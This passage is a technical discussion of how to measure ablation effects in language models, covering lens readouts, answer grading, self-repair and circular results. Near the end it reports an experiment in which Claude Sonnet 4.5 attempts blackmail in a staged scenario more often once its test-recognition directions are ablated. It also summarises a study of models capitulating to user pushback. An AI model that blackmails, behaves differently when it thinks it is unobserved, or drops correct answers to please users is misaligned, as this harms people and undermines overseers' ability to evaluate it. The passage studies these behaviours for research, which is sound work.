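The sum doesn't shrink in this way, but one token can dominate it. "Paul" accounts for 96% of the loss in the example, which is fine because "Paul" is the part of the answer that matters. Suppose instead that the ablation had left "Paul" at −0.1 and lowered the full stop to −2.5, because the model now tends to end with a line break. The sum and the mean would be the same, but the model would still answer "Saint Paul". The two cases differ only in the losses for individual tokens, so these are worth printing for a sample of prompts. Accepting any token that can end the answer, as Huang and Liu do with their non-digit rule, removes this particular problem.

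### Forcing the text or letting the model write

Teacher forcing needs no sampling, so the same two runs always give the same number. It also keeps the runs comparable by giving both models the same preceding text at each position. If the ablated model wrote its own answer and began with "The" instead of "Saint", its second token would follow different text from the clean model's. Comparing the two answers position by position would then mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the new wording, and the difference would grow along the answer.

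Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, force the text for this reason. The clean model first writes a response, and the ablated model then receives it token by token. The readout is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the response. It needs no correct answer, so it works for prompts such as one asking how humans might adapt to living underwater. They ranked attention heads by synergy, the information that two heads carry jointly and neither carries alone. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than ablating heads in random order.

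KL divergence doesn't measure whether the predictions got worse, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also measured accuracy on mathematics problems, this time adding random noise to the weights of the chosen heads instead of ablating them. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the synergistic heads, which also had the largest effect on KL divergence. This supports the ranking of the heads, but since both the intervention and the readout changed, it doesn't establish how well KL divergence tracks accuracy.

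Another option is to force the correct answer, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They studied models that reason through six hidden vectors instead of written steps. They replaced one vector with zeros, took a prediction from a later step and averaged the KL divergence over the tokens of the correct answer. The wording around the answer followed each model's training, with "###" before the answer for models trained with Coconut and "The answer is" for models trained with CODI. They forced the answer for stability, because sampled answers vary a good deal from run to run, especially short ones.

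The wording can affect the size of such an average. If the fixed words count toward T, the same damage to the number gives a smaller average after "The answer is" than after "###". Li, Bai and colleagues rescale each model's results before they compare patterns of influence, which removes most of this difference, but it would remain in a comparison of the raw averages.

Whether the text is the clean model's response or the correct answer, the ablated model has to continue text it might never produce. The clean model's response is natural for the clean model, which wrote it, but may not be for the ablated model. If the clean model gets the question wrong, the correct answer may be one that neither model would write. In the "Saint Paul" example, the ablation doesn't lower the probability of the full stop, but the ablated model writes "Paul" after "Saint" only 8% of the time, so it seldom reaches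 the point where that probability is measured.

Forced text can also restore the information that the ablation removed. Suppose the clean response names Texas in its first sentence and Austin in its second. By the second sentence, the ablated model has "Texas" in its context, and its predictions may return to normal. If it had generated its own text, it might have written "California" and then "Sacramento". An average over a long forced response can therefore understate the damage a user would see.

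Li, Bai and colleagues tested whether a reasoning step was necessary by zeroing it, letting the model answer, and counting how often the answer changed. The flip rate reached 10% to 20% or more on school mathematics for several models, and mostly stayed below 10% on commonsense questions. On yes-or-no questions, they also measured when the model settles on an answer. Under forced scoring, one answer dominated from the early steps onward. A probe that read the hidden vectors directly showed support for both answers until a clear drop at the last step. The forced score is the better guide to what the model would output at each step, but it can't rule out that the other answer is still present inside the model.

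### How scores compare with completed replies

Huang and Liu checked their scores against the model's completed answers. On the prompt where 17 became 15, they raised the strength of the edit in small steps. By interpolation, the two scores crossed at about 0.93 of the standard strength. The written answer switched between 0.875 and 1, so the scores and the answers agreed as closely as the step size allowed.

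Whether a fall in log-odds changes the answer also depends on the starting value. In the same test on a second prompt, the log-odds of "7" over "5" fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the model still answered 17. That fall of 0.36 is close to the 0.42 that changed the answer on the first prompt.

Greedy replies can also exaggerate an effect. On the first prompt, the score for 17 fell from 0.60 to 0.49, while the greedy answer changed from always 17 to always 15. But Huang and Liu warn against reading their scores as reply frequencies. The scores leave out numbers written as words and count a decimal point as the end of a number. They also depend on the chat format. On six questions with a fixed opening, adding an empty block for reasoning raised the average score for 17 from 0.28 to 0.85.

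Measuring how often a model gives each answer requires sampling replies from it. With the range set to 1 to 40, Huang and Liu zeroed a single neuron in Qwen3-4B and sampled 32 replies per prompt, each continuing from an opening the model had written earlier for that prompt. The share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%. When the model also generated the opening during the test, with the neuron off at every position, the share rose from 4% to 90%. The second test changed both the opening text and the extent of the ablation, so the larger increase can't be attributed to free generation alone. A careful comparison would keep the ablation the same and change only whether the opening is reused or newly generated.

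### Grading the text

Scoring generated answers requires a rule for which ones are correct. Exact match compares the reply with a list of accepted answers, usually after lowercasing it and removing punctuation. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects "Austin, Texas" unless the list contains it. An ablation that only made the model wordier, changing "Austin" to "The answer is Austin", would lower the score from 1 to 0.

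Searching the reply for an accepted answer avoids this but creates the opposite problem, because "It isn't Austin" now counts as correct. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used string matching only to preselect trivia questions that a model could answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, 381 questions passed, and a judge that considered the whole reply later accepted 345 of them.

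Overlap scores give partial credit for shared words. A common one, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the reply). F1 can score a wrong answer well above a correct one. If the reference is "The capital is Austin", the wrong reply "The capital is Dallas" matches three of the four words and scores 0.75. The correct reply "Austin" has perfect precision but a recall of one quarter, so it scores 0.4. Overlap makes more sense for long answers in which most of the words carry content.

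A human or a language model can judge meaning instead. Aamir and Bin Adil had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the answer each reply finally committed to as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear. One of them then graded 200 replies without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.707, just above the threshold of 0.70 they had set beforehand.

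Disagreement on one reply in five sounds fatal for an effect of a few percentage points, but it depends on how the errors fall. If the judge wrongly fails a share a of correct answers and wrongly passes a share b of incorrect ones, and does so equally in both runs, then

measured change = (1 − a − b) × true change

In the sample of 200, the judge marked 14 of 92 correct answers as incorrect and 6 of 73 incorrect answers as correct. If these error rates are the same with and without the ablation, they multiply the true change by about 0.77, so a change of 6 points would look like 4.6. Errors of this kind can't produce an apparent effect when the true effect is zero.

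The judge's errors can create a false effect if they are more common in one run than the other. If an ablation makes the replies vaguer and the judge handles vague replies badly, the error rate will differ between the runs. In Aamir and Bin Adil's sample, the rate varied with the kind of prompt, from 12% to 31%, though with so few replies this could be chance. Their sample also came from the two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the main result concerns one with 7 billion. It is safer to check the judge against a human grader on replies from the clean and ablated runs of the model being studied, without telling the grader which run each reply came from.

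### Refusals, abandoned answers and repetition

Some replies contain no answer to grade. Suppose an ablation has this effect on 100 replies.

| Run | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Ablated | 60 | 15 | 25 |

Wrong answers fell from 20% to 15% of all replies but stayed at 20% of the replies that committed to an answer. Correct answers fell from 80% to 60% of all replies. A researcher could report an improvement, no change or serious damage depending on the rate, so the results should include the full counts whichever rate is the main one.

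Aamir and Bin Adil ran into this problem in a study of capitulation, where a model gives a right answer but backs down when the user objects. They counted a flip only if the model committed to a wrong answer, and recorded replies without a clear answer separately as abandoned. On 15 questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B flipped after an emotional objection but not after a simple "Are you sure?", and on 37 it did the reverse, a ratio of 0.41. Counting abandoned answers as well raised the ratio to 1.47, which reversed the direction of the difference, though the reversed difference was not statistically significant.

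Some replies counted as abandoned answers don't withdraw the answer. When the user claimed that friends disagreed, some models objected to the premise by replying that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of those first counted as abandoned, depending on the model. An ablation that affected only this habit would change the abandonment rate without changing how often the model withdraws its answers. Aamir and Bin Adil addressed this problem by grading all retracted answers a second time.

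The main experiment projected a "capitulation direction" out of every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell by 4.8 percentage points, from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Abandoned answers also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the drop in flips didn't come from the model abandoning more answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate rose by 1.4 points (interval −2.0 to +4.8), or by 0.4 points when abandoned answers were excluded.

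These rates cover only questions that the model at first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This restriction is necessary for measuring how often the model abandons a correct answer, but it excludes every question where the ablation made the first answer wrong. Flip rates like these should therefore be reported with accuracy on the first reply.

Another defect in the Llama run was repetitive text, which a test for repeated sequences found in 94 replies (13.3%) in each arm. The ablation didn't cause this, since the clean arm was affected equally. The problem appeared with the software that allows interventions inside the model. When the same weights ran in ordinary generation software, fewer than 1% of replies were repetitive. If the clean replies had come from the ordinary software and the ablated replies from the intervention software, nearly all of the repetition would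 have looked like an effect of the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by generating both arms in the same way.

Broken replies can dilute an effect even when each condition has the same number of them. If the ablation couldn't affect any of them, a fall of 4.8 points among the other replies would appear as 4.2 overall. That is still well outside the interval for Llama, so repetition alone doesn't explain the missing effect. However, the repetition does mean that the test was run on a model that was working unusually poorly.

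Even the precision of the arithmetic can change the text. When Aamir and Bin Adil repeated one of their runs with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, 10% to 12% of the verdicts changed, more than twice the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Cutting replies off at a fixed length also causes errors. In one of Huang and Liu's tests, three of twelve replies reached the limit before giving an answer, and for two of those the automatic grader took a number from the unfinished explanation as the answer. Counting cut-off replies as having no answer prevents this.

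## Reading the answer from inner layers

Readouts of the final answer measure how much an ablation changed it, but not where in the model the damage began. If the model stops answering "Austin" after a researcher ablates a head in layer 15, the head may have supplied "Texas", the request for a capital, or "Austin" itself. A lens readout helps separate these cases by converting the residual stream at an inner layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

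### Three lenses and direct logit attribution

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers. It applies only the model's last two steps, the final rescaling and the unembedding, to the inner vector. With h for the residual stream at some layer and u(w) for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token w, the score is

s(w) = u(w) · norm(h)

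Reading the answer from an inner layer works if that layer stores a word along the same direction that the output uses for it. This is mostly true of late layers but often not of early ones.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) first passes the vector through a correction, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer:

s(w) = u(w) · norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final prediction from the current contents of the stream.

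*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final vector moves when one nudges each number in the inner vector slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts:

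J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

s(w) = u(w) · norm(Jh)

Because J also covers later positions, a high score means the vector tends to make the model produce w at the current position or a later one. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

A small example without the rescaling shows the difference. Suppose the output direction for "Austin" is (1, 0) and the one for "Texas" is (0, 1), but layer 15 stores "Texas" as (2, 0). Later layers usually swap the two coordinates. The logit lens gives "Austin" a score of 2 and "Texas" a score of 0. J includes the swap, so Jh is (0, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives "Austin" a score of 0 and "Texas" a score of 2.

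Direct logit attribution reads a single component instead of the whole stream. If a is the vector the component adds at the last position, and n is the number by which the final rescaling divides the stream, the component contributes

c(w) = u(w) · a / n

to the logit of w. For an attention head, a researcher can split a further, into one part for each token the head attends to. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate why this helps with two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention there but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". The other puts only 8% there and adds 1.3 to the score of "Yuki". An attention map would single out the wrong head.

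### What the lenses show on the way to an answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a two-step question about the color of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

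*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why the tuned lens reads out conclusions before the model has computed them. A fitted lens learns whatever usually accompanies the current state, including the results of later layers. A Jacobian describes the response to a change too small to trigger that later computation.

For a wider test, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor part of the next token. They scored each lens by how often this word was among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two-step questions. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a line break or followed a full stop, so predicting that token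 gave no clue to the intermediate word.

For an ablation study, this makes the tuned lens a poor detector of "Texas" but still a reasonable guide to the model's leaning towards "Austin". Its apparent advantage in early layers also disappears when a researcher subtracts one run from another. Apart from the rescaling, the effect of an ablation on the tuned-lens score is

u(w) · A(h_clean − h_ablated)

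The tuned lens's vector b cancels when the ablated readout is subtracted from the original one. Gurnee and colleagues found that A is close to the identity in the first third of the model, where nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b. The two lenses should therefore give almost the same ablation effect at those depths.

### Finding the layer where the score falls

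To locate an effect, a researcher runs the model with and without the ablation, applies the lens at every later layer and subtracts. Suppose a head in layer 15 acts at the token "Dallas". The researcher reads "Texas" at that token and the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" at the last one. The results might look like this:

| Layer | Fall in the score of "Texas" | Fall in the lead of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
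| 16 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 26 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 34 (output) | 0.3 | 1.5 |

"Texas" falls right after the ablation, but "Austin" doesn't fall until ten layers later. This suggests that the head supplied the state and that later layers depended on it to find the capital. Ablating a head that wrote "Austin" directly would lower the "Austin" column immediately and leave the "Texas" column unchanged.

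Comparing layers down a column is less reliable than comparing runs at one layer, because a lens can be more sensitive at some depths than at others. The drop from 2.6 to 1.5 may mean that the last layers repaired part of the damage, or only that the lens exaggerates the damage at layer 26. An ablated stream can also differ from any activations the researcher used to fit the lens. For both reasons, the timing is worth checking with an intervention.

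Gurnee and colleagues read intermediate results from the inner layers of Claude Opus 4.5 on the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The Jacobian lens's top-ranked answer was 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths matter for the computation. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

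### Whether an unspoken concept is gone

A drop in the score for "Texas" is evidence that the ablation removed the concept. This evidence is weaker when the ablation projects out the direction the lens reads, because the ablation then sets the score directly.

A low lens score doesn't show that all information about the concept has gone. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the model's full representation of an intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split this vector into a part that 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part carried roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's changed the answer accordingly in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens scores at their clean values, the answer changed in only 6%. So the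 lens directions held most of what the model used, even though most of the representation's variance lay outside them.

A high score also does not show that the model uses the concept for the task at hand. With a Spanish passage in the prompt, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the residual stream changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected the foreign sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

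The reverse also happens. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens. The number did appear when Claude was asked how long a line was. A researcher who ablated a component during the first task could not have checked whether the number disappeared, because the lens didn't show one before the ablation.

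All three lenses score only single tokens, so for "photosynthesis" the Jacobian lens can at best show "phot". The language of the tokens can also mislead. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers showed the English word "big", and swapping "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. The swap is good evidence that the English direction matters. But *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* points out that English words may also rank highly because their output vectors are longer, which spreads their scores more widely and puts more of them near the top. A change in rank between two languages therefore needs to be checked against the scores of unrelated words in both.

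### Direct and total effect

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes straight into the output scores, whereas an ablation gives the total effect, which includes the response of later layers. To compare the two on the logit difference, let d again be the difference between the output vectors of the correct token and its rival, and let ã be what the component adds after the ablation. Then

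direct effect = d · (a − ã) / n

Calculating the direct effect needs no second run if ã is known, because the rest of the model is held fixed. The total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect. A head that supplies "Texas" may write nothing towards "Austin" and have a direct effect of zero, yet its total effect could be 3 because later layers use "Texas". Another head may write 1.5 towards "Austin" but have a total effect of only 0.4.

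Gema and colleagues note that the direct effect leaves out how later layers change a component's output. A later attention head may strengthen or cancel that output, and the output may favor the answer only after an MLP transforms it nonlinearly. A tuned lens can correct for the average linear part of these changes, but no linear lens can capture the nonlinear step.

They also measured how far the two kinds of effect disagree by ranking heads in two ways. The first ranking used each head's direct contribution to the answer. The second used how much the logit difference recovered when the head's activation was patched from a run with the relevant passage into a run without it. The top ten heads in the two rankings overlapped by only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma, the direct ranking's top ten included first-layer heads that were missing from the patching ranking's top ten.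 Those heads may write something that later layers cancel, or they may equally belong to a group that produces the effect together, so that no single head matters much.

### Self-repair

When later layers offset part of an ablation, researchers speak of self-repair. Its net size is

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

A head with a direct effect of 1.5 and a total effect of 0.4 has self-repair of 1.1, so the rest of the model compensated for 73% of the loss. The formula is useful mainly for late components. For an early head that supplies "Texas", the result would be negative, because the harm to components that depended on the head outweighs any repair.

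McGrath and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts and compared direct with total effects. A later attention layer often compensated by contributing more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the most likely token, also did so less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it is not obvious why it would learn to compensate for missing parts.

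Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied single heads on ordinary text across several model families. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete, and varied so much that the model overcorrected on some prompts. One cause of self-repair was the final rescaling, which could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Rescaling alone can repair part of the loss from an ablation. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference before rescaling, the other components add 9, and rescaling divides the total by n = 3. The logit difference is 12/3 = 4, of which the head contributes 1. Removing the head also shortens the final vector, which lowers n to, say, 2.8. The logit difference becomes 9/2.8 = 3.21, so the total effect is 0.79. This is 21% less than the head's contribution, although no other component changed its output.

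Copy suppression is another way later layers can repair the effect of an ablation. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied lowers the score of a word that earlier layers have predicted too strongly. If a researcher ablates the source of that prediction, the head has less to suppress, and the word recovers some of its score. None of this repair requires a backup component whose role is to replace lost ones. The amount of repair can also depend on how strongly the researcher intervenes.

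Self-repair is another reason a small total effect doesn't show that a component contributed little. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect distinguishes a head that writes nothing from one whose removal the model compensates for.

### The readouts behind the Jacobian lens results

Gurnee and colleagues used different readouts for different ablations, and the choice of readout affects what their results support. In the broadest experiment, they found the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at every token position and projected them out across a band of layers. They spared any token among the ten most likely next tokens in the clean run to avoid deleting the answer. The three ablation strengths differed only in how many layers they covered.

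The heaviest ablation cut accuracy on 50 two-step questions from near its maximum to near zero. On ordinary text, the readout was top-1 match, the share of positions where the most likely next token stayed the same, and it fell much less. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ablation selectively disrupts reasoning. Some of the difference could come from the readouts, since a next token with a large lead stays the most likely after damage that would change a closer decision. Measuring a logit difference on both kinds of text would have tested this directly.

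The differences also appear between scores on a battery of fourteen tasks, which strengthens the conclusion. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage stayed at or near normal under the heaviest ablation. Scores on translation, summarizing and two-step questions fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. School mathematics scores fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately.

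A second experiment measured the same ablation with both a lens readout and output readouts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy Jacobian-lens directions strongly and faithfully from one position to another. They set the outputs of the top 1% to zero and compared the result with the result for five random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Readout | No ablation | Copying heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
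|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changes | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports a concept planted in its activations | 0.54 | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |

These heads would look unimportant if judged only by next-token changes. The lens shows that ablating them disturbs the inner layers, and the third row identifies a behavior that depends on them. The first two rows aren't on a common scale, though. One of 25 tokens can easily drop out of a list, whereas the second readout changes only when another token overtakes the leading one.

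To compare the lenses as tools for intervention, Gurnee and colleagues projected out each lens's direction for the intermediate word and measured the KL divergence of the output. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions caused about twice as much divergence as removing the other lenses' directions. The paper is inconsistent about where they ablated. The text gives only the position at which they read the lens, but the caption to the results gives all positions. KL divergence also can't distinguish the loss of "Texas" from general damage. Their swap test is more specific, since a swap succeeds only if the top answer becomes the one that fits the new intermediate word. Swaps with Jacobian-lens directions succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, well above the rates for the other two lenses.

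### Replications on other models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication in which the reviewer and two collaborators fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts for both reading and swapping concepts, and report success with misspelled words. They did not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, and the reviewer says experimental error or a weaker model may be the reason.

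On two-step questions the swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. The same result would follow if the direction for "France" resembled the one for "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs with similar directions, but finds the evidence from Claude convincing because in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate word worked better than swapping the answer. The general method has also worked on a second model family, but the part closest to the Dallas question remains unsettled for models other than Claude.

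An independent replication on GPT-2 was much less favorable. It tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence improved its early ranks up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the replication counts the Jacobian lens as better at one of 23 layers, but the two were effectively tied there, with a rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

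The main test agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength, because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the steps before it. The GPT-2 replication didn't test whether the lens recovers an intermediate word such as "Texas", but the lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead. That result is harder to dismiss, because the lens's formula averages over later positions.

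One reply is that GPT-2 may be too small to test the claim. The two versions have 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on them, which leaves little for a correction to fix. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have the same structure. The reply is reasonable, but it also means a researcher working on a small model can't assume the lens will work as well there as it does on Claude.

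The GPT-2 tests also showed that a lens can do well on rank readouts by favoring common tokens, which are often right by chance. When the replication zeroed all but the largest 1% of the entries of J, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. Across 60 prompts, however, it had ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas. Before reporting that an ablation lowered the rank of "Texas", a researcher should check that the lens ranks "Texas" higher on the Dallas prompt than on prompts about other states.

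### The circularity objection

Researchers often use lenses and direct attribution to choose what to ablate, which can make a result true by construction. If a researcher picks the heads with the largest u(w) · a for the answer token w, then removing them lowers the answer's logit by that amount, apart from any self-repair. The logit would fall whether the heads found the answer in the prompt, recalled it from training or simply favored that word.

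Gema and colleagues address this objection in their retrieval study. They wanted to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer depends on the meaning of a passage and can't just be copied. Each head's score was its total direct contribution to the answer token from the relevant passage, minus its average contribution from other stretches of text of the same length. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads and had the model answer 800 new questions. The readout was ROUGE-L, which scores generated text by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, allowing gaps.

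The results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads ablated were:

| How they chose the heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Direct contribution to the answer | 0.000 |
| Attention to the passage, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Copying the attended word, on a literal retrieval task | 0.292 |
| Copying the attended word, on the non-literal retrieval task | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were ablated. Generated text is a more demanding readout than the logit used to select the heads, but the two aren't fully independent, because a large enough fall in the answer's logit will change the text. Much of the argument therefore depends on the controls.

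Gema and colleagues' main control is to ablate the heads at the bottom of their ranking. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from text outside the relevant passage. If removing any large contribution to the answer were enough to lower ROUGE-L, ablating these heads should have lowered it, but ablating up to 50 of them left it near its normal level. However, the bottom group may also include heads that read the passage and lower the answer's logit, since these get negative scores too, and ablating them would help the model.

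The attention-based ranking shows more clearly that choosing heads by their direct contribution can't explain the collapse. This ranking ignores what a head writes, so it can't favor heads for promoting the answer token, yet ablating its top 50 heads still removed almost two thirds of the score. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating its top 20 heads even did more damage than ablating the top 20 from the direct ranking, leaving a score of 0.118 against 0.369.

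Ablating the heads with the highest direct scores left the recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic near normal, so the model could still produce answers in general. The same ablation reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20 on two other benchmarks, which require combining facts from a long text and were not used to choose the heads. Across six models and both benchmarks, ablating the heads ranked highest by direct score caused the largest fall in only 6 of 12 cases, so the evidence that these heads serve retrieval is stronger for the Qwen models than for the others.

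The ablation method also helps. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query, the vector that determines which text the head attends to, but did not change the matrices that determine what it writes. They describe the replacement as an average query in the main text and as zeros in an appendix. In either case, the head can no longer find the passage but can still write information from the text it now attends to.

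The same objection applies to some of the Jacobian lens results. Gurnee and colleagues ablated directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Because these directions are defined as the ones that lead the model to say such words, that fall alone shows little about what the model had recognized. Blackmail attempts, which rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses, are a more independent readout. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that a model which never writes "this is a test" goes on to reason from different text. Comparing only responses that didn't mention a test, with and without the ablation, would reduce this problem. The reviewer does expect some real effect, because the unablated model never attempted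 blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test.

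## When full ablation makes a readout uninformative

Choosing heads by what they write towards an answer guarantees part, and sometimes all, of an ablation result in advance. In other experiments, the readout has no room to change, or it collapses for reasons unrelated to the question. These failures have four main causes.

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The ablation itself sets the readout | The ablated value is the same on every prompt | Try to calculate the result from the clean run alone |
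| Floor or ceiling | The clean score is already at one end of its range | Use a graded readout and sort prompts by the model's confidence |
| General damage | Unrelated answers fail too | Test other tasks, perplexity and random components |
| Redundancy | No effect, although patching points to the component | Ablate components together and vary the prompt |

### Results fixed by construction

Suppose a researcher thinks that layer 15 stores "Texas" along a direction d of length one. The researcher projects d out of the residual stream h at that layer and reports how far the "Texas" readout, h·d, falls. After the ablation, the readout is

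h′·d = (h − (h·d)d)·d = h·d − (h·d)(d·d) = 0

because d·d = 1. This holds on every prompt, whether or not the model uses d, and it would hold for a random direction too. The drop is h·d − 0, which is just the clean value. If it is 3.2 on the Dallas prompt and 0.4 on a prompt about France, the clean model had more of d on the Dallas prompt, but the researcher could have learned that without ablating anything.

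A weaker ablation has the same problem. Removing only a fraction α of the component along d gives

h′·d = h·d − α(h·d) = (1 − α)(h·d)

With h·d = 4, the readout is 3 at α = 0.25, 2 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1. A plot of these values is a straight line that looks like a dose-response curve, but it only reflects the arithmetic of subtracting a fraction α of the component along d. Replacing that component with its average m doesn't help either, because the readout is then m on every prompt.

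The readout along another direction e at the same layer and position drops by (h·d)(d·e), or by α times that for a partial ablation. This drop also depends only on the clean vector and the angle between the two directions. A lens adds a rescaling step, which changes the number, but a researcher could still calculate it without running another layer of the model.

Such a readout is useful for testing the code, because any value other than the predicted one means the ablation went wrong. Armstrong (2026) uses predictable results this way in *Written Once, Read Differently*. The study examines how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, shifts its answer to another, such as whether chess is a game. Armstrong sets the first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measures the resulting difference in the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, which Armstrong calls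 the coupling.

The two conversations differ in a single token, the first answer. Removing the difference between their residual streams at that token in every layer makes the two runs practically identical, so the coupling has to disappear. In the tests, the remaining fraction of the coupling ranged from −0.003 to 0.004. Armstrong reports this as a sanity check, not a finding.

The paper's main ablation could have left the coupling intact. Armstrong averaged the difference over many questions to get one shared direction, ablated it across a band of layers and measured the coupling for people, animals and activities not used in the averaging. Arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a direction averaged over questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians will account for the coupling between two questions about penguins. In 19 instruction-tuned models, between −0.03 and 0.15 of the coupling remained,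 compared with 0.75 to 1.06 after ablating a random direction.

Readouts later in the model can therefore still give surprising results. If later layers don't use d, the logit difference, the KL divergence and the generated text will hardly change. One exception is projecting out the difference between the output directions of "Austin" and "Sacramento" after the last layer, which forces their logit difference to zero.

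A readout along d at a later layer is partly fixed. Let w be everything that layers 16 to 20 add to the stream in the clean run, and w′ what they add after an ablation at layer 15. The drop at layer 20 is

(h·d + w·d) − w′·d = h·d + (w − w′)·d

The ablation guarantees the h·d term, and the other term is the response of the later layers. If h·d is 4, w·d is 1, and w′·d is 3, the readout falls by 2. The later layers put back 2 of the 4 units that the ablation removed, which is a real finding. If the researcher ablates d at every layer, this readout is again zero by construction.

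A readout of zero, like a low lens score, doesn't mean the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. Suppose a layer stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails on every prompt, but a new one can read y from the second copy.

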